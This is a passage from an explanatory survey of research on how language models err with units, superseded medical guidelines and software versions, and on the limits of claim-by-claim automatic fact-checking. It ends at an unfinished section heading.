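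Models may also fail to notice a unit error once it is in their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' working on math problems. Arithmetic mistakes often prompted a model to recheck its work, but unit mistakes "frequently cascade silently". GPT-4o-mini, for example, accepted a wrong intermediate value and carried it through to the final answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected. Many of the problems didn't specify a unit for the answer, which makes the results harder to interpret.

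*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) classified mistakes in medical calculations, such as treating a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L, which is about 1.5 mg/dL, as 134 mg/dL. Llama 3.1 8B made 204 unit-conversion errors when it reasoned unaided. The number fell only to 181 when it could run its calculations as computer code, but to 107 when it was given the correct formula and to 83 with both. The formulas probably helped more than better arithmetic because they include the units that each input needs.

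Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, sent 726,000 requests for normal laboratory ranges to three older OpenAI models. For 75 laboratory measurements, fewer than 80% of the answers wrote the unit the same way. Many of the differences were only in spelling, such as "liter" and "litre", so this is not an error rate. But one answer gave the normal range for hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45 percent. A search for "hematocrit 0.36 to 0.45" would confirm those numbers because they are correct as fractions, but they are a hundred times too small as percentages.

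Even an answer key can contain unit errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audited a popular test of medical calculation and found more than 20 errors in the test's own calculators. One calculator multiplied by a conversion factor when it should have divided, so a model that converted the unit correctly could have lost marks.

High scores on dosage tests don't show whether a model will notice a missing unit. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) compared 101 nurses and three models on nine dosing questions. ChatGPT-4o and a Claude model answered all nine correctly, the nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B scored 67%. One question was how many milliliters to give a 10 kg child who needs 10 mg of dipyrone per kilogram, from a bottle with 1.25 g in every 5 ml. The answer is 0.4 ml. Because the question includes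 the weight, its unit and the concentration, it tests arithmetic and the conversion of grams to milligrams, but not whether the model would ask what "26.5" means without a unit, or whether the parent has drops or syrup.

A test could measure that by leaving out the unit and counting a request for it as the right answer. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a test on over-the-counter medicines, does something similar. It lets models answer "ambiguous" as well as yes or no, so they don't have to guess when a question lacks a detail that decides the dose.

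## Version and date: superseded guidelines and old software

The expression `7 / 2` gives 3 in version 2 of the programming language Python and 3.5 in version 3. A 2007 tutorial that teaches the first result is still accurate for Python 2, but a reader who runs Python 3 will get the second.

A statement is *superseded* when it was correct, its source still exists, and a later document or release has replaced it. It applies only to a period of time or a range of versions. People usually go wrong by applying an old statement to a newer case, as the tutorial's reader does. They can also do the reverse, as when someone maintaining a Python 2 script follows a page about Python 3.

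### Why old pages keep confirming old answers

A writer can say that a page covers California law, but can't know when a later document will replace it. Readers could catch many of the mismatches in earlier sections by reading the whole page carefully, but with outdated advice they may learn only when it began. Some publishers add a notice to old editions, but copies, summaries and forum answers that repeat the old advice often never get one.

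The right edition of a guideline for a case is the latest one that had taken effect by the date of the case. But every edition is a reliable source, so a lookup can also confirm advice from an edition that doesn't apply.

Old advice has also had more time to spread. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, grouped medical questions by the year of the guideline that answered them. The models' accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at their training cutoff. The researchers suggest that newer advice appears less often in training data than older guidelines, which other writers have cited for years. They didn't test this, but it would explain the gradual decline.

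A lookup can also wrongly suggest that something doesn't exist. PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library (a collection of code that other programs can call). Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) found in *LibEvoBench* that PyTorch's `torch.Size` component had been available since the earliest releases but was missing from the official documentation until version 2.4, in July 2024. A programmer using an older release could have searched the manual for that release and concluded that PyTorch had no such component.

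### When the newest version is the wrong one

An obvious remedy is to use the newest edition every time, but that is right only if the case is dated tₙ or later.

Many programmers work with old releases. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 files in which public software projects list the libraries they need. Projects often "pin" a library, meaning they require one exact version. The pinned versions covered nearly the whole release history of the three libraries studied, and many were several years old. Some of these projects may be dormant, but active teams also delay upgrades because a new release can break working code.

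In law, the date of the events often decides which version of a statute applies. A tenant who left a rent-stabilized apartment before New York's fourteen-day deadline covered it would go wrong by relying on the current statute, just as some of the chatbots that Ryan and Hardie tested went wrong by relying on outdated divorce law.

A patient being treated today nearly always needs the current guideline. But a researcher interpreting a 2018 trial, or a court reviewing a doctor's decision from that year, has to know what the guideline recommended then.

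A medical guideline can be wrong even while it is current, because it is a judgment about what helps patients. Law and software mostly avoid this problem, since a statute creates the deadline it states and a software release creates its own commands. If a new edition of a guideline drops a drug because a trial showed that it never worked, the drug didn't work in 2018 either. The 2018 edition can still show what experts advised that year, but it is a poor guide to whether the drug helped anyone.

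### A changed recommendation for thyroid cancer

Thyroid cells absorb iodine, so doctors can look for thyroid cancer elsewhere in the body by giving the patient a little radioactive iodine-131 and scanning for it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in the American National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) guidelines on when to do this scan for tumors that have invaded nearby tissue and that surgeons cannot remove.

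| | Before the change | Version 1.2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Routine whole-body scan with iodine-131 | Immediate radiotherapy from outside the body, or drugs that act throughout it |
| Case it fits | A decision made under the old advice | A decision made under the new advice |

Huang and colleagues cite version 1.2026 for the new advice. They also cite an earlier edition, version 1.2025.

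Suppose a patient with such a tumor asks a chatbot in 2026 what should happen next, and it replies that the usual step is a whole-body iodine scan. A search for that phrase will find older guidelines and articles that support the answer. They come from the right organization and cover the right disease and kind of patient, but they are out of date. A patient who waits for the scan could lose time before treatment.

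The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose an AI summary of an older medical record describes the scan as standard care. An evaluator who checks the summary against version 1.2026 will mark a correct statement as an error.

Even "the 2026 guideline" may not identify a single version. Huang and colleagues report that NCCN issues four to six versions a year of its guideline on the most common type of lung cancer, and one to three a year of its guideline on the main type of liver cancer. Two people who consult either guideline in the same year may therefore read different advice.

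### Asking models about old and current editions

Guan and colleagues tested whether language models can tell such editions apart. They collected more than 20,000 articles that looked like guidelines and arranged the real ones into 3,411 series, each containing one organization's successive guidelines on one topic. From these they extracted 721 changes and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The options were the current advice, the superseded advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". Each model saw every question three times, with the options in a different order each time.

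| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Either wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |

The remaining responses were invalid or "I don't know". When GPT-5 picked one of the three incorrect options, it picked the superseded advice 84% of the time (15.05 out of 17.92). For the much smaller Llama model, the share was 64%. GPT-5 made fewer errors, but a larger share of them matched an older guideline, much as in the earlier example with 100 answers.

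The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older edition, so that the superseded advice became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. Without search tools, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on the current editions and 37.7% on the old ones. With one set of search tools it scored 85.3% and 51.9%, and with another, 76.6% and 43.6%. In one failure that the researchers examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a general web search had added other documents. The researchers attribute the wrong answer to the conflict between these sources.

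In a third test, Guan and colleagues asked models whether the old and new versions of a recommendation each agreed with the latest guideline in every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old version to the new one at about the right year in only 3.6% of cases. That is the most alarming figure, but the multiple-choice results are better evidence that these models struggle with dates. The third test required a consistent pattern across 54 answers, so one or two stray responses could apparently spoil it. The researchers also counted the old recommendation as correct in every year before the change, including years before its own guideline came out, so a model that correctly rejected it for those early years would have lost the mark. Finally, the percentages fit a sample of only 55 cases.

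GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models may do better on all three tests.

### When the model has the new guideline in front of it

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether models can update a recommendation when they don't have to find the new evidence themselves. They extracted 1,709 changes to individual recommendations from the same collection of guideline series. They gave each model the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the response recognized the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

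| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Models mostly don't repeat old advice, though the last column could suggest that they do. Qwen3-4B, the small model the researchers studied most closely, failed to include the whole change in 41.5% of its responses but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. More often, a response left out a condition or misstated the strength of the recommendation. Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses and found 144 incomplete, but they judged 83 of these acceptable and the other 61 clinically incorrect.

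Old content survived most often when the new edition adjusted an existing recommendation. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.6% of cases where the guideline had widened the group of eligible patients, 9.2% where it had narrowed the group, and 3.0% where it had added something new. An answer that keeps an old age limit is out of date, and it can also be wrong for the population if it recommends the treatment for patients the current guideline excludes.

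When the researchers also instructed Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old, the share of responses with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of complete updates barely changed.

GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded most of the answers, so its mistakes could have affected every stage. The clinicians' review makes this less worrying, although the clinicians were somewhat stricter, judging 52.0% of the 300 responses complete, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5. A bigger limitation here is that the newer edition was always the right one. Zeng and colleagues say they did not test whether a model can determine which version applies to a particular patient.

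### An answer key that went out of date

Huang and colleagues instead trained new guidance into the model. To measure the effect, they built SEER-Bench from 1,992 cases in an American cancer registry, covering 16 types of cancer. The model has to work out each cancer's stage (how far it has spread). They then turned recommendations that Qwen3-4B had rejected, but that the current NCCN guidelines supported, into training questions in four formats.

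The best training format was the extended matching question, in which several patients' cases share one list of possible answers. It raised accuracy on SEER-Bench from 57.6% to 64.8%. Two methods that gave the model retrieved text instead of training it reached 59.6% and 60.0%. Some much larger models scored about the same without this training, including Claude Opus 4.6 (67.3%) and GPT-5.4 (65.1%). Before training, Qwen3-4B was less accurate on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions (54.5%) than on cases with fewer changes (62.6%). The cases with more changes may also be harder for other reasons.

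An evaluator's answer key can go out of date. Experts compared the key for MedGUIDE, an older test, with the latest guidelines. It still matched on 92.2% of questions about the main type of liver cancer, but on only 43.8% of those about the most common type of lung cancer.

| Qwen3-4B's accuracy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, MedGUIDE | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| Lung cancer, MedGUIDE (mostly outdated key) | 32.7% | 23.2% |
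| Lung cancer, SEER-Bench (current key) | 44.8% | 58.4% |

The SEER-Bench results suggest that the training did not damage the model's knowledge of lung cancer, although someone who had only the MedGUIDE lung score would conclude that it had.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same outdated lung questions. If the experts audited the questions that the models answered, at most 43.8 points of that score can come from questions whose answers are still current, so Gemini gave an answer that no longer matches the guideline on at least 41% of the questions. Some of those questions may not list the current advice as an option, but a high score on this part of MedGUIDE is still poor evidence that a model can recommend current lung cancer treatment.

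### A PyTorch function that a web search could not confirm

Version boundaries are clearer in software than in medicine, because a release either contains a function or doesn't. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that still failed on one of these questions.

The task was to calculate I₀(x), the modified Bessel function of the first kind of order zero, which appears in physics and signal processing. The instructions were to use PyTorch's special functions if the installed version had them and another library if it didn't. By the researchers' account, PyTorch gained these functions in version 1.10. The right answer therefore depends on the release:

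- **Version 1.10:** call `torch.special.i0`.
- **Earlier versions:** call `scipy.special.i0`, from the scientific library SciPy.

The project used version 1.10. The assistant, Zencoder, recognized that the version mattered and searched the web several times, but found no page that clearly confirmed whether 1.10 included the function. It then wrote the function from scratch instead of using either library.

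For values of x below 15, the assistant added up a series, which works well. For larger values it used the approximation eˣ/√(2πx). The exact function is larger than this by a factor of

1 + 1/(8x) + 9/(128x²) + …

At x = 20, the second term is 1/160, so the assistant's result was about 0.6% too low. The test allowed an error of about 0.001%, so the code failed.

Misra and colleagues suggest adding one correction term, but they print it with a minus sign, which would roughly double the error. With the correct plus sign, the result would still be off by about 0.02% at x = 20 and would still fail. Calling the built-in function is better.

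The assistant asked the right question but couldn't find the answer, though running one line of code on the installed copy of PyTorch would have given it. This was not strictly a mismatch, since the assistant didn't apply a fact from the wrong release.

GitChameleon 2.0 contains 328 such problems, based on releases of 26 Python libraries from 2014 to 2023. Each prompt specified the version, and the researchers ran the resulting code in that version. The strongest models solved about 48% to 51% on the first attempt. With documentation, GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 58.5%. Letting models see the error from a failed test often helped more; it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 48.8% to 65.9%. An agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search solved 41.7% when it couldn't run code and 55.3% when it could. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what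 current models can do.

### Calls that fail and calls that keep working

When a program uses a function from a library, programmers say that it *calls* the function. A new release can affect an old call in several ways:

| Change | Example | What the old code does |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | `scipy.histogram` is gone, and `numpy.histogram` replaces it | Stops with an error |
| Different argument name | The installed release expects `baseurl`, but the code has `base_url` | Stops with an error |
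| Deprecation | `bw` gives way to `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` | May still run, perhaps with a warning |
| Silent change | `7 / 2` in Python 2 and Python 3 | Runs and gives a different result |

The first example comes from *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the second from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026). Both errors are a nuisance, but the programmer discovers them as soon as the line runs.

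A *deprecated* call is one that the library's developers advise against and usually plan to remove. In the table's example, from GitChameleon 2.0, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn, and it used the deprecated argument `bw`. The attempt failed because the benchmark's test prohibited that argument. A programmer without such a test might have seen a chart and assumed the code was fine.

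Whether a deprecated call counts as an error depends on what the asker needs. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two scoring policies: *lenient* scoring accepts a deprecated call if it still works, while *strict* scoring accepts only calls that the developers still support. Lenient scoring is enough for a student who will run a script once, but a team that plans to upgrade next month needs strict scoring because the new version may not include the call.

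Wu and colleagues wrote 335 lenient and 82 strict tasks for generating code, and almost the same numbers for moving existing code to another version. They chose the strict tasks by looking for deprecation warnings, so the two groups contain different problems. A model's strict and lenient scores could therefore differ because of the tasks as well as the policy.

Silent changes are the hardest to catch because the code runs in both versions and a lookup confirms that the call exists. Le-Anh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how often code runs but is still wrong. They built VersionExec from 316 programming tasks and ran the models' code with older and newer versions of the libraries. When models had no information about the libraries, 413 of the 737 errors were assertion errors, which usually mean that the code ran but its result failed a test. Supplying the installed library's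 source code cut the other errors from 324 to 256, but assertion errors went from 413 to 420. Many of the assertion errors were probably ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to versions. Still, an evaluator who checks only that the code runs would miss more than half of the failures.

### How much it helps to name the version

Adding "in Germany" to a legal question was enough for most of the strong models in CrossLex, but adding a version number to a programming question seems to help much less.

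Cipollone and colleagues tested this with newer models than the other software studies here. Their benchmark, LibEvoBench, has about 124,000 questions on 29 releases of PyTorch, SciPy and the numerical library NumPy. They separated *stable* functions, which were identical in every release covered, from *evolving* ones, which a release had added, removed or modified.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
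|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |

In one task, models had to fill in a missing function call in real code. Giving them a description of what the function does raised their average accuracy score by 10 to 20 points out of 100. Adding the library's version brought no further measurable improvement.

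The models seldom named a function from the wrong release. When unsure, they tended to choose common functions that exist in most releases, which is sensible if the common function does what is needed. But when they had to list a function's arguments from memory, generally 6% to 14% of their answers belonged to a different release.

The models had no tools and no time to reason before answering. In a further test on PyTorch, reasoning raised the scores, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened toward the newest releases. An agent that can read documentation would presumably do better, but Cipollone and colleagues object that it will look something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar call that still runs gives no sign of one. People who check only suspicious answers have the same problem. The researchers did not test complete agents, so how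 often this happens in practice is unknown.

VersionExec gives a slightly more favorable picture of version numbers. The table shows the percentage of tasks that models solved on the first attempt with the older libraries:

| Information supplied | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 26.7 | 31.5 |
| Library name and version | 26.5 | 28.6 | 35.3 |
| Official documentation | 25.3 | 30.8 | 35.6 |
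| Source code of the installed library | 29.4 | 33.0 | 37.7 |

The name and version added two to four points, and the source code added five to six. With newer libraries and no extra information, each model scored about ten points higher than in the first row. Models did worse on the old releases in VersionExec, but in LibEvoBench they scored worst on evolving functions in the newest releases. Neither study tested why, but both results could be true if models do best on the releases that appear most often in their training data, which may be neither the oldest nor the newest.

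Ashik and colleagues tested how models respond when the supplied information contradicts what they learned in training. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries released after December 2023, which was after most of the tested models had finished training. With a short description of the change, the models' code adopted it 74.6% of the time, and 42.6% of that code ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%, and prompts that made the models reason or review their own work added about 11 points. When models failed to adopt the change, they used the old call in 16.4% of cases and left out the new one in 42.1%. As with the guidelines, outdated knowledge explained only some of the failures. The 11 models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old.

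### Version numbers in software and editions in medicine

A software project often has a file with a line such as `torch==1.10.0`, so an assistant with access to the project can read the version without asking. But patients hardly ever mention a guideline's edition, and most have no reason to know that guidelines have editions.

Yet a missing guideline edition may do less harm than this suggests. A patient who asks about treatment today almost always needs the current advice, so a model that assumes the newest edition will usually be right, provided it knows that edition. The same assumption fails more often for software, because a programmer's project may well depend on an old release. Software versions are labelled more clearly than guideline editions, but for questions about past care, the medical record normally includes the date of each visit, which can serve as a label.

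A programmer can also test code directly by running it in the installed version, where removed calls fail within seconds. A patient who follows superseded advice may see no sign of the error for months, and even then the cause may be unclear. Doctors and evaluators therefore have to rely on finding the latest guideline before anyone acts on the answer.

A version number still doesn't show what has changed. Under semantic versioning, a common convention, only a change in the first number, as from 1.9 to 2.0, should break existing code, but Cipollone and colleagues note that developers don't always follow it. The version number also helps only if whoever answers the question or checks the answer has it. A programmer who pastes a few lines of code into a chatbot usually leaves out the project's version file, so an evaluator who later reads the conversation has as little information about the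 release as about which guideline applied to a patient.

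## What is lost when an answer is checked claim by claim

Automatic fact-checkers usually split a long answer into short claims and check each one separately. This is a good way to find a wrong date in a biography, but it can give a perfect score to advice that is wrong for the person who asked.

### How the score works

The standard method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each containing a single piece of information.
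2. A search system retrieves passages about each claim from a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia or a medical library.
3. A model reads the passages and labels the claim as supported or not supported.
4. The checker reports the share of claims that have support.

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced this kind of score in *FActScore* (2023), where they used it to evaluate biographies written by language models. For an answer y that contains the set of claims A, and a source of knowledge C, the score is

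f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C],

where the sum runs over every claim a in A, and each term is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average of f over the prompts it answers. The researchers point out that this measures precision (how much of what the answer states has support) and ignores recall (how much of what it should have stated is there). A model can therefore raise its score by saying less or by declining to answer.

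*OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are fairly safe for biographies, where the right answer also hardly depends on who is asking. They are less safe for medical and legal advice, where the right answer can depend on the person's circumstances.

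### A wrong answer that scores five out of five

Suppose a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant asks a chatbot what she can take for a headache, without mentioning the pregnancy. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, and a checker splits its reply into five claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug | Supported |
| Ibuprofen relieves headaches | Supported |
| Pharmacies sell ibuprofen without a prescription | Supported |
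| Adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen at a time | Supported |
| Adults should wait at least four hours between doses | Supported |

The answer scores 5/5. But doctors advise against ibuprofen from about the 20th week of pregnancy because it can harm the baby, so the answer is wrong for her.

If the chatbot had added a correct warning about pregnancy, the sentence she needed most, the score would still have been 100% (6/6). If it had instead added that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, the score would have dropped only to 83% (5/6), because a dangerous claim counts the same as a trivial one.

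Some newer methods give riskier claims more weight, as *VetScore* (2026) does for veterinary answers. The weighting would lower the score of the answer with the false claim about pregnancy, but not the score of the original answer. If claim i has weight wᵢ and every claim has support, the weighted score is Σwᵢ / Σwᵢ = 1, whatever the weights are.

The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which different methods produced an average of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. One false claim in an average biography would lower the score by about 5 percentage points with the coarsest method and 3 with the finest.

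### Adding context back to a claim

Splitting an answer into claims can separate a claim from the words that explain it. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson contains the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". Nobody can check this without knowing who "she" is. If the checker replaces "she" with "Ann Jansson", a page about a different Ann Jansson may seem to confirm the claim. The claim must say "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" to be safe to check.

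This rewriting is called *decontextualisation*, and it can go too far. If the claim also included the footballer's date of birth and her club, a page would have to confirm those details too, and few pages would. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose two criteria for what they call a *molecular fact*:

- **Decontextuality.** The claim means the same on its own as it did in the answer.
- **Minimality.** Of all the rewrites that achieve this, it is the one that the most documents would support.

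Researchers ran an experiment to measure the harm from adding too much detail to a claim. One ChatGPT answer contained the claim "The album was released in 2018", which a model rewrote as "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". They then had a model write an article that confirmed the year but didn't mention that the album was a compilation. A checker that reads this article may reject the whole claim, and a reader will then think the year is wrong.

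With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of claims lost their support in this way, and the researchers judged that 72.5% of those did contain too much context. With a more careful prompt, the figures were 3.9% and 43.8%. The problem therefore affected about 9.7% of all claims with the simple prompt and 1.7% with the careful one, an average of roughly 6%. If each claim in a 15-claim answer independently had a 6% chance of this problem, about 60% of answers would have at least one such claim (1 − 0.94¹⁵). The true share is probably lower, since the researchers designed the articles to cause the problem.

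One rewriting method uses a model to check whether a name refers to more than one person or thing, then adds only the detail needed to tell them apart. This works for Ann Jansson, a name that several people share. But the method would leave "Adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen at a time" unchanged, because it would find no other drug called ibuprofen.

### Context that only the asker has

A rewriting model can take context from the answer and sometimes from the question. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), for example, the model that checks the rewritten claims receives the user's question, the sentence and the text around it, and the prompt forbids outside knowledge. That rule is sensible because without it the model might invent context, but it also means the rewriting can't restore a detail the asker never gave.

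Whether decontextualisation helps the pregnant woman depends on her question and on how the chatbot words its reply:

| Her question | The reply | Claim after rewriting | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the pregnancy | "You can take 400 mg of ibuprofen" | Someone who is 30 weeks pregnant can take 400 mg of ibuprofen | Not supported |
| Mentions the pregnancy | "Adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen" | Adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen | Supported |
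| Doesn't mention it | "You can take 400 mg of ibuprofen" | You can take 400 mg of ibuprofen | Supported |

In the first row, the rewriting turns the application step into a claim that a search can refute. This advantage of decontextualisation depends on the word "you". The sentence in the second row already makes sense on its own, so the model has nothing to fill in, even though the decisive detail is in the question.

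In the third row, "you" could be anyone. *TriQua* (2026) uses a prompt in which the model should pass a claim as "Inherited Ambiguity" if it is vague because the original text was vague too. That is a fair way to judge the step that split the answer, since that step lost nothing. But the checker will then search for the dose and find the one for adults in general, whoever is asking.

### True statements in a false order

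Splitting an answer into claims can also hide how they relate. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this with MontageLie, a collection of misleading summaries made from true statements. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, which suggests that it provoked the violence.

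The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a fluent story in the new order. In the versions that were easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of the pairs of events were in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 15% in the hardest.

Each evaluator scored the summaries against the original text. The table shows how often each would score a correct summary above a false one, so guessing would give 50%.

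| Evaluator | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole summary | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |

GPT-4o mini did about 14 points better when it read the whole summary than when it checked the claims separately. FActScore did no better than guessing, even when nearly all the events were in reverse order. The models are old, and a current one would probably do better on whole summaries, but it wouldn't help much with FActScore, because each claim is true on its own. Zheng and colleagues also propose DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as the claims, and report that it beats existing methods of this kind by more than 8%.

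Every claim in a MontageLie story passes when checked separately, as does every claim in a mismatched answer. But a MontageLie story is false for every reader, and anyone can discover this by comparing it with the original text. The ibuprofen answer is fine for most adults and doesn't distort how its claims relate to each other, so DoveScore would also give it full marks.

### Claims that are wider than their sources

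An answer can omit a limit given in its source. In one trial, the drug levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin for children with convulsive status epilepticus, a dangerously long seizure. An answer that cites this trial for patients in general omits the fact that it studied only children.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForceBench, a test of whether models detect such changes. It has 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one stays within what the passage supports and the other goes slightly too far. In 40 pairs, the second claim is too broad, for example because it omits the subgroup, jurisdiction or version. In the rest, the second claim overstates the passage in other ways, such as changing "may" to "will" or presenting an old figure as current.

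A model fails a pair if it rates the exaggerated claim at least as highly as the careful one. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 47.2% of the time when asked only whether the passage supported the claim, and 24.5% of the time when asked whether the passage justified the claim at full strength. Listing the five kinds of exaggeration in the prompt didn't lower the rate further. These rates combine all five kinds, and the researchers chose difficult examples, so the rates don't measure how often real citations are too narrow.

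ForceBench compares a claim with its source, both of which the checker can see. If an answer keeps the words "in children" but the asker is an adult, the source still fully supports the claim, so a high rating is correct under the test's rules.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested the reverse situation, in which the claim is specific and the evidence concerns other patients. One claim was about olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, as maintenance treatment after a patient's first chemotherapy. The researchers added a study in which olaparib delayed the growth of the cancer in patients who had relapsed, and so were at a different stage of treatment. The model had to decide whether the study's patients and treatment matched the claim, as in GRADE's assessment of indirectness.

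GPT-5.5 used the applicable study and ignored the positive but out-of-scope one in all 15 attempts, five each for claims about olaparib, melanoma and atrial fibrillation. In a separate test, models only had to pick the applicable study from two, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-5.5, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 8B were always right. Gemma 3 4B was right all 10 times for olaparib but only 5 times out of 10 for each of the other two claims, the same score a model would get by always choosing the first study.

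The result for GPT-5.5 is encouraging, but it covers only three medical questions, because the repeated attempts used the same text. The task also made scope hard to overlook, since each claim specified its patients and the instructions listed "out of scope" as a possible label. The ibuprofen claims, however, say only "adults", so a model that followed the same instructions perfectly would accept evidence about adults in general.

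### How often the evidence has the wrong scope

In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted scope problems in a working checker. They used chatbot answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. The answers were to questions about mental health and pregnancy care. The checker split the answers into claims and retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million. A model then labeled 200 passages from each of four search systems by how well their scope fitted the claim.

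| Scope of the passage | Worst search system | Best search system |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly matches the claim | 7.5% | 27% |
| Too broad or too narrow | 57.5% | 56% |
| Not applicable, mostly because the passage is irrelevant | 35% | 17% |

For a third system, 71.5% of passages were too broad or too narrow. Even excluding the passages in the last row, only about 12% to 33% matched the claim exactly.

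Most of the verdicts may still have been right. With ten passages per claim, one good match may be enough, and a broader passage can still support a narrower claim. Sometimes the checker also has to do a calculation. In one of the researchers' examples, the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen, and the passage gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram. The two agree for someone who weighs between 40 and 80 kg (400 ÷ 10 and 400 ÷ 5), but only if the passage applies to adults.

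The count compares evidence with claims, so it doesn't measure how often a claim failed to fit the person who asked. It also excludes outdated evidence, because the collection doesn't date its passages.

The checker missed most of the errors that clinicians found. Five clinicians reviewed the marked sentences again and confirmed errors in 86 of them. With the best search system, GPT-5.4 refuted a claim in 22 of the 86 (25.6%). Counting every claim without clear support as an error would have caught 55.8% of the 86, but more than half of the flagged sentences would have been correct. The study doesn't report how many of the missed errors concerned scope.

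### Checking a claim against a patient's record

A checker that had the asker's medical record could test whether a claim fits the asker as well as whether it is true in general. In *MediEval*, Qu and Färber (2025) used records from 2,015 hospital admissions to test whether models distinguish between a statement being medically true and the patient's record supporting it. One patient took omeprazole for acid reflux. A statement that reflux is treated with a different class of drug was medically correct, but this patient's record didn't support it.

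The researchers measured how often models labeled such true but unsupported statements as both true and supported. After training on the task, 13 open models made this mistake at rates ranging from 20.5% for Mixtral 8x7B to 40.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model labels these statements accurately. Llama 3.2 1B made the mistake 27.3% of the time but labeled almost none of the statements correctly, so it must have given most of them some other wrong label.

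Training Llama 3.1 8B on pairs that contrasted supported truths with unsupported ones reduced the rate from 28.2% to 18.2%. These models are fairly small or old, and the best current ones may do much better.

"True but unsupported" also covers more than mismatches. The other reflux drug might have suited this patient, but the record didn't mention it. The ibuprofen answer is closer to another of Qu and Färber's examples, in which a model has learned that metformin, a diabetes drug, is unsafe in severe kidney disease but fails to account for that disease in a patient's record. An ordinary claim-level score would not count this as an error if every sentence the model wrote was true.

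### Should a checker talk to the asker?

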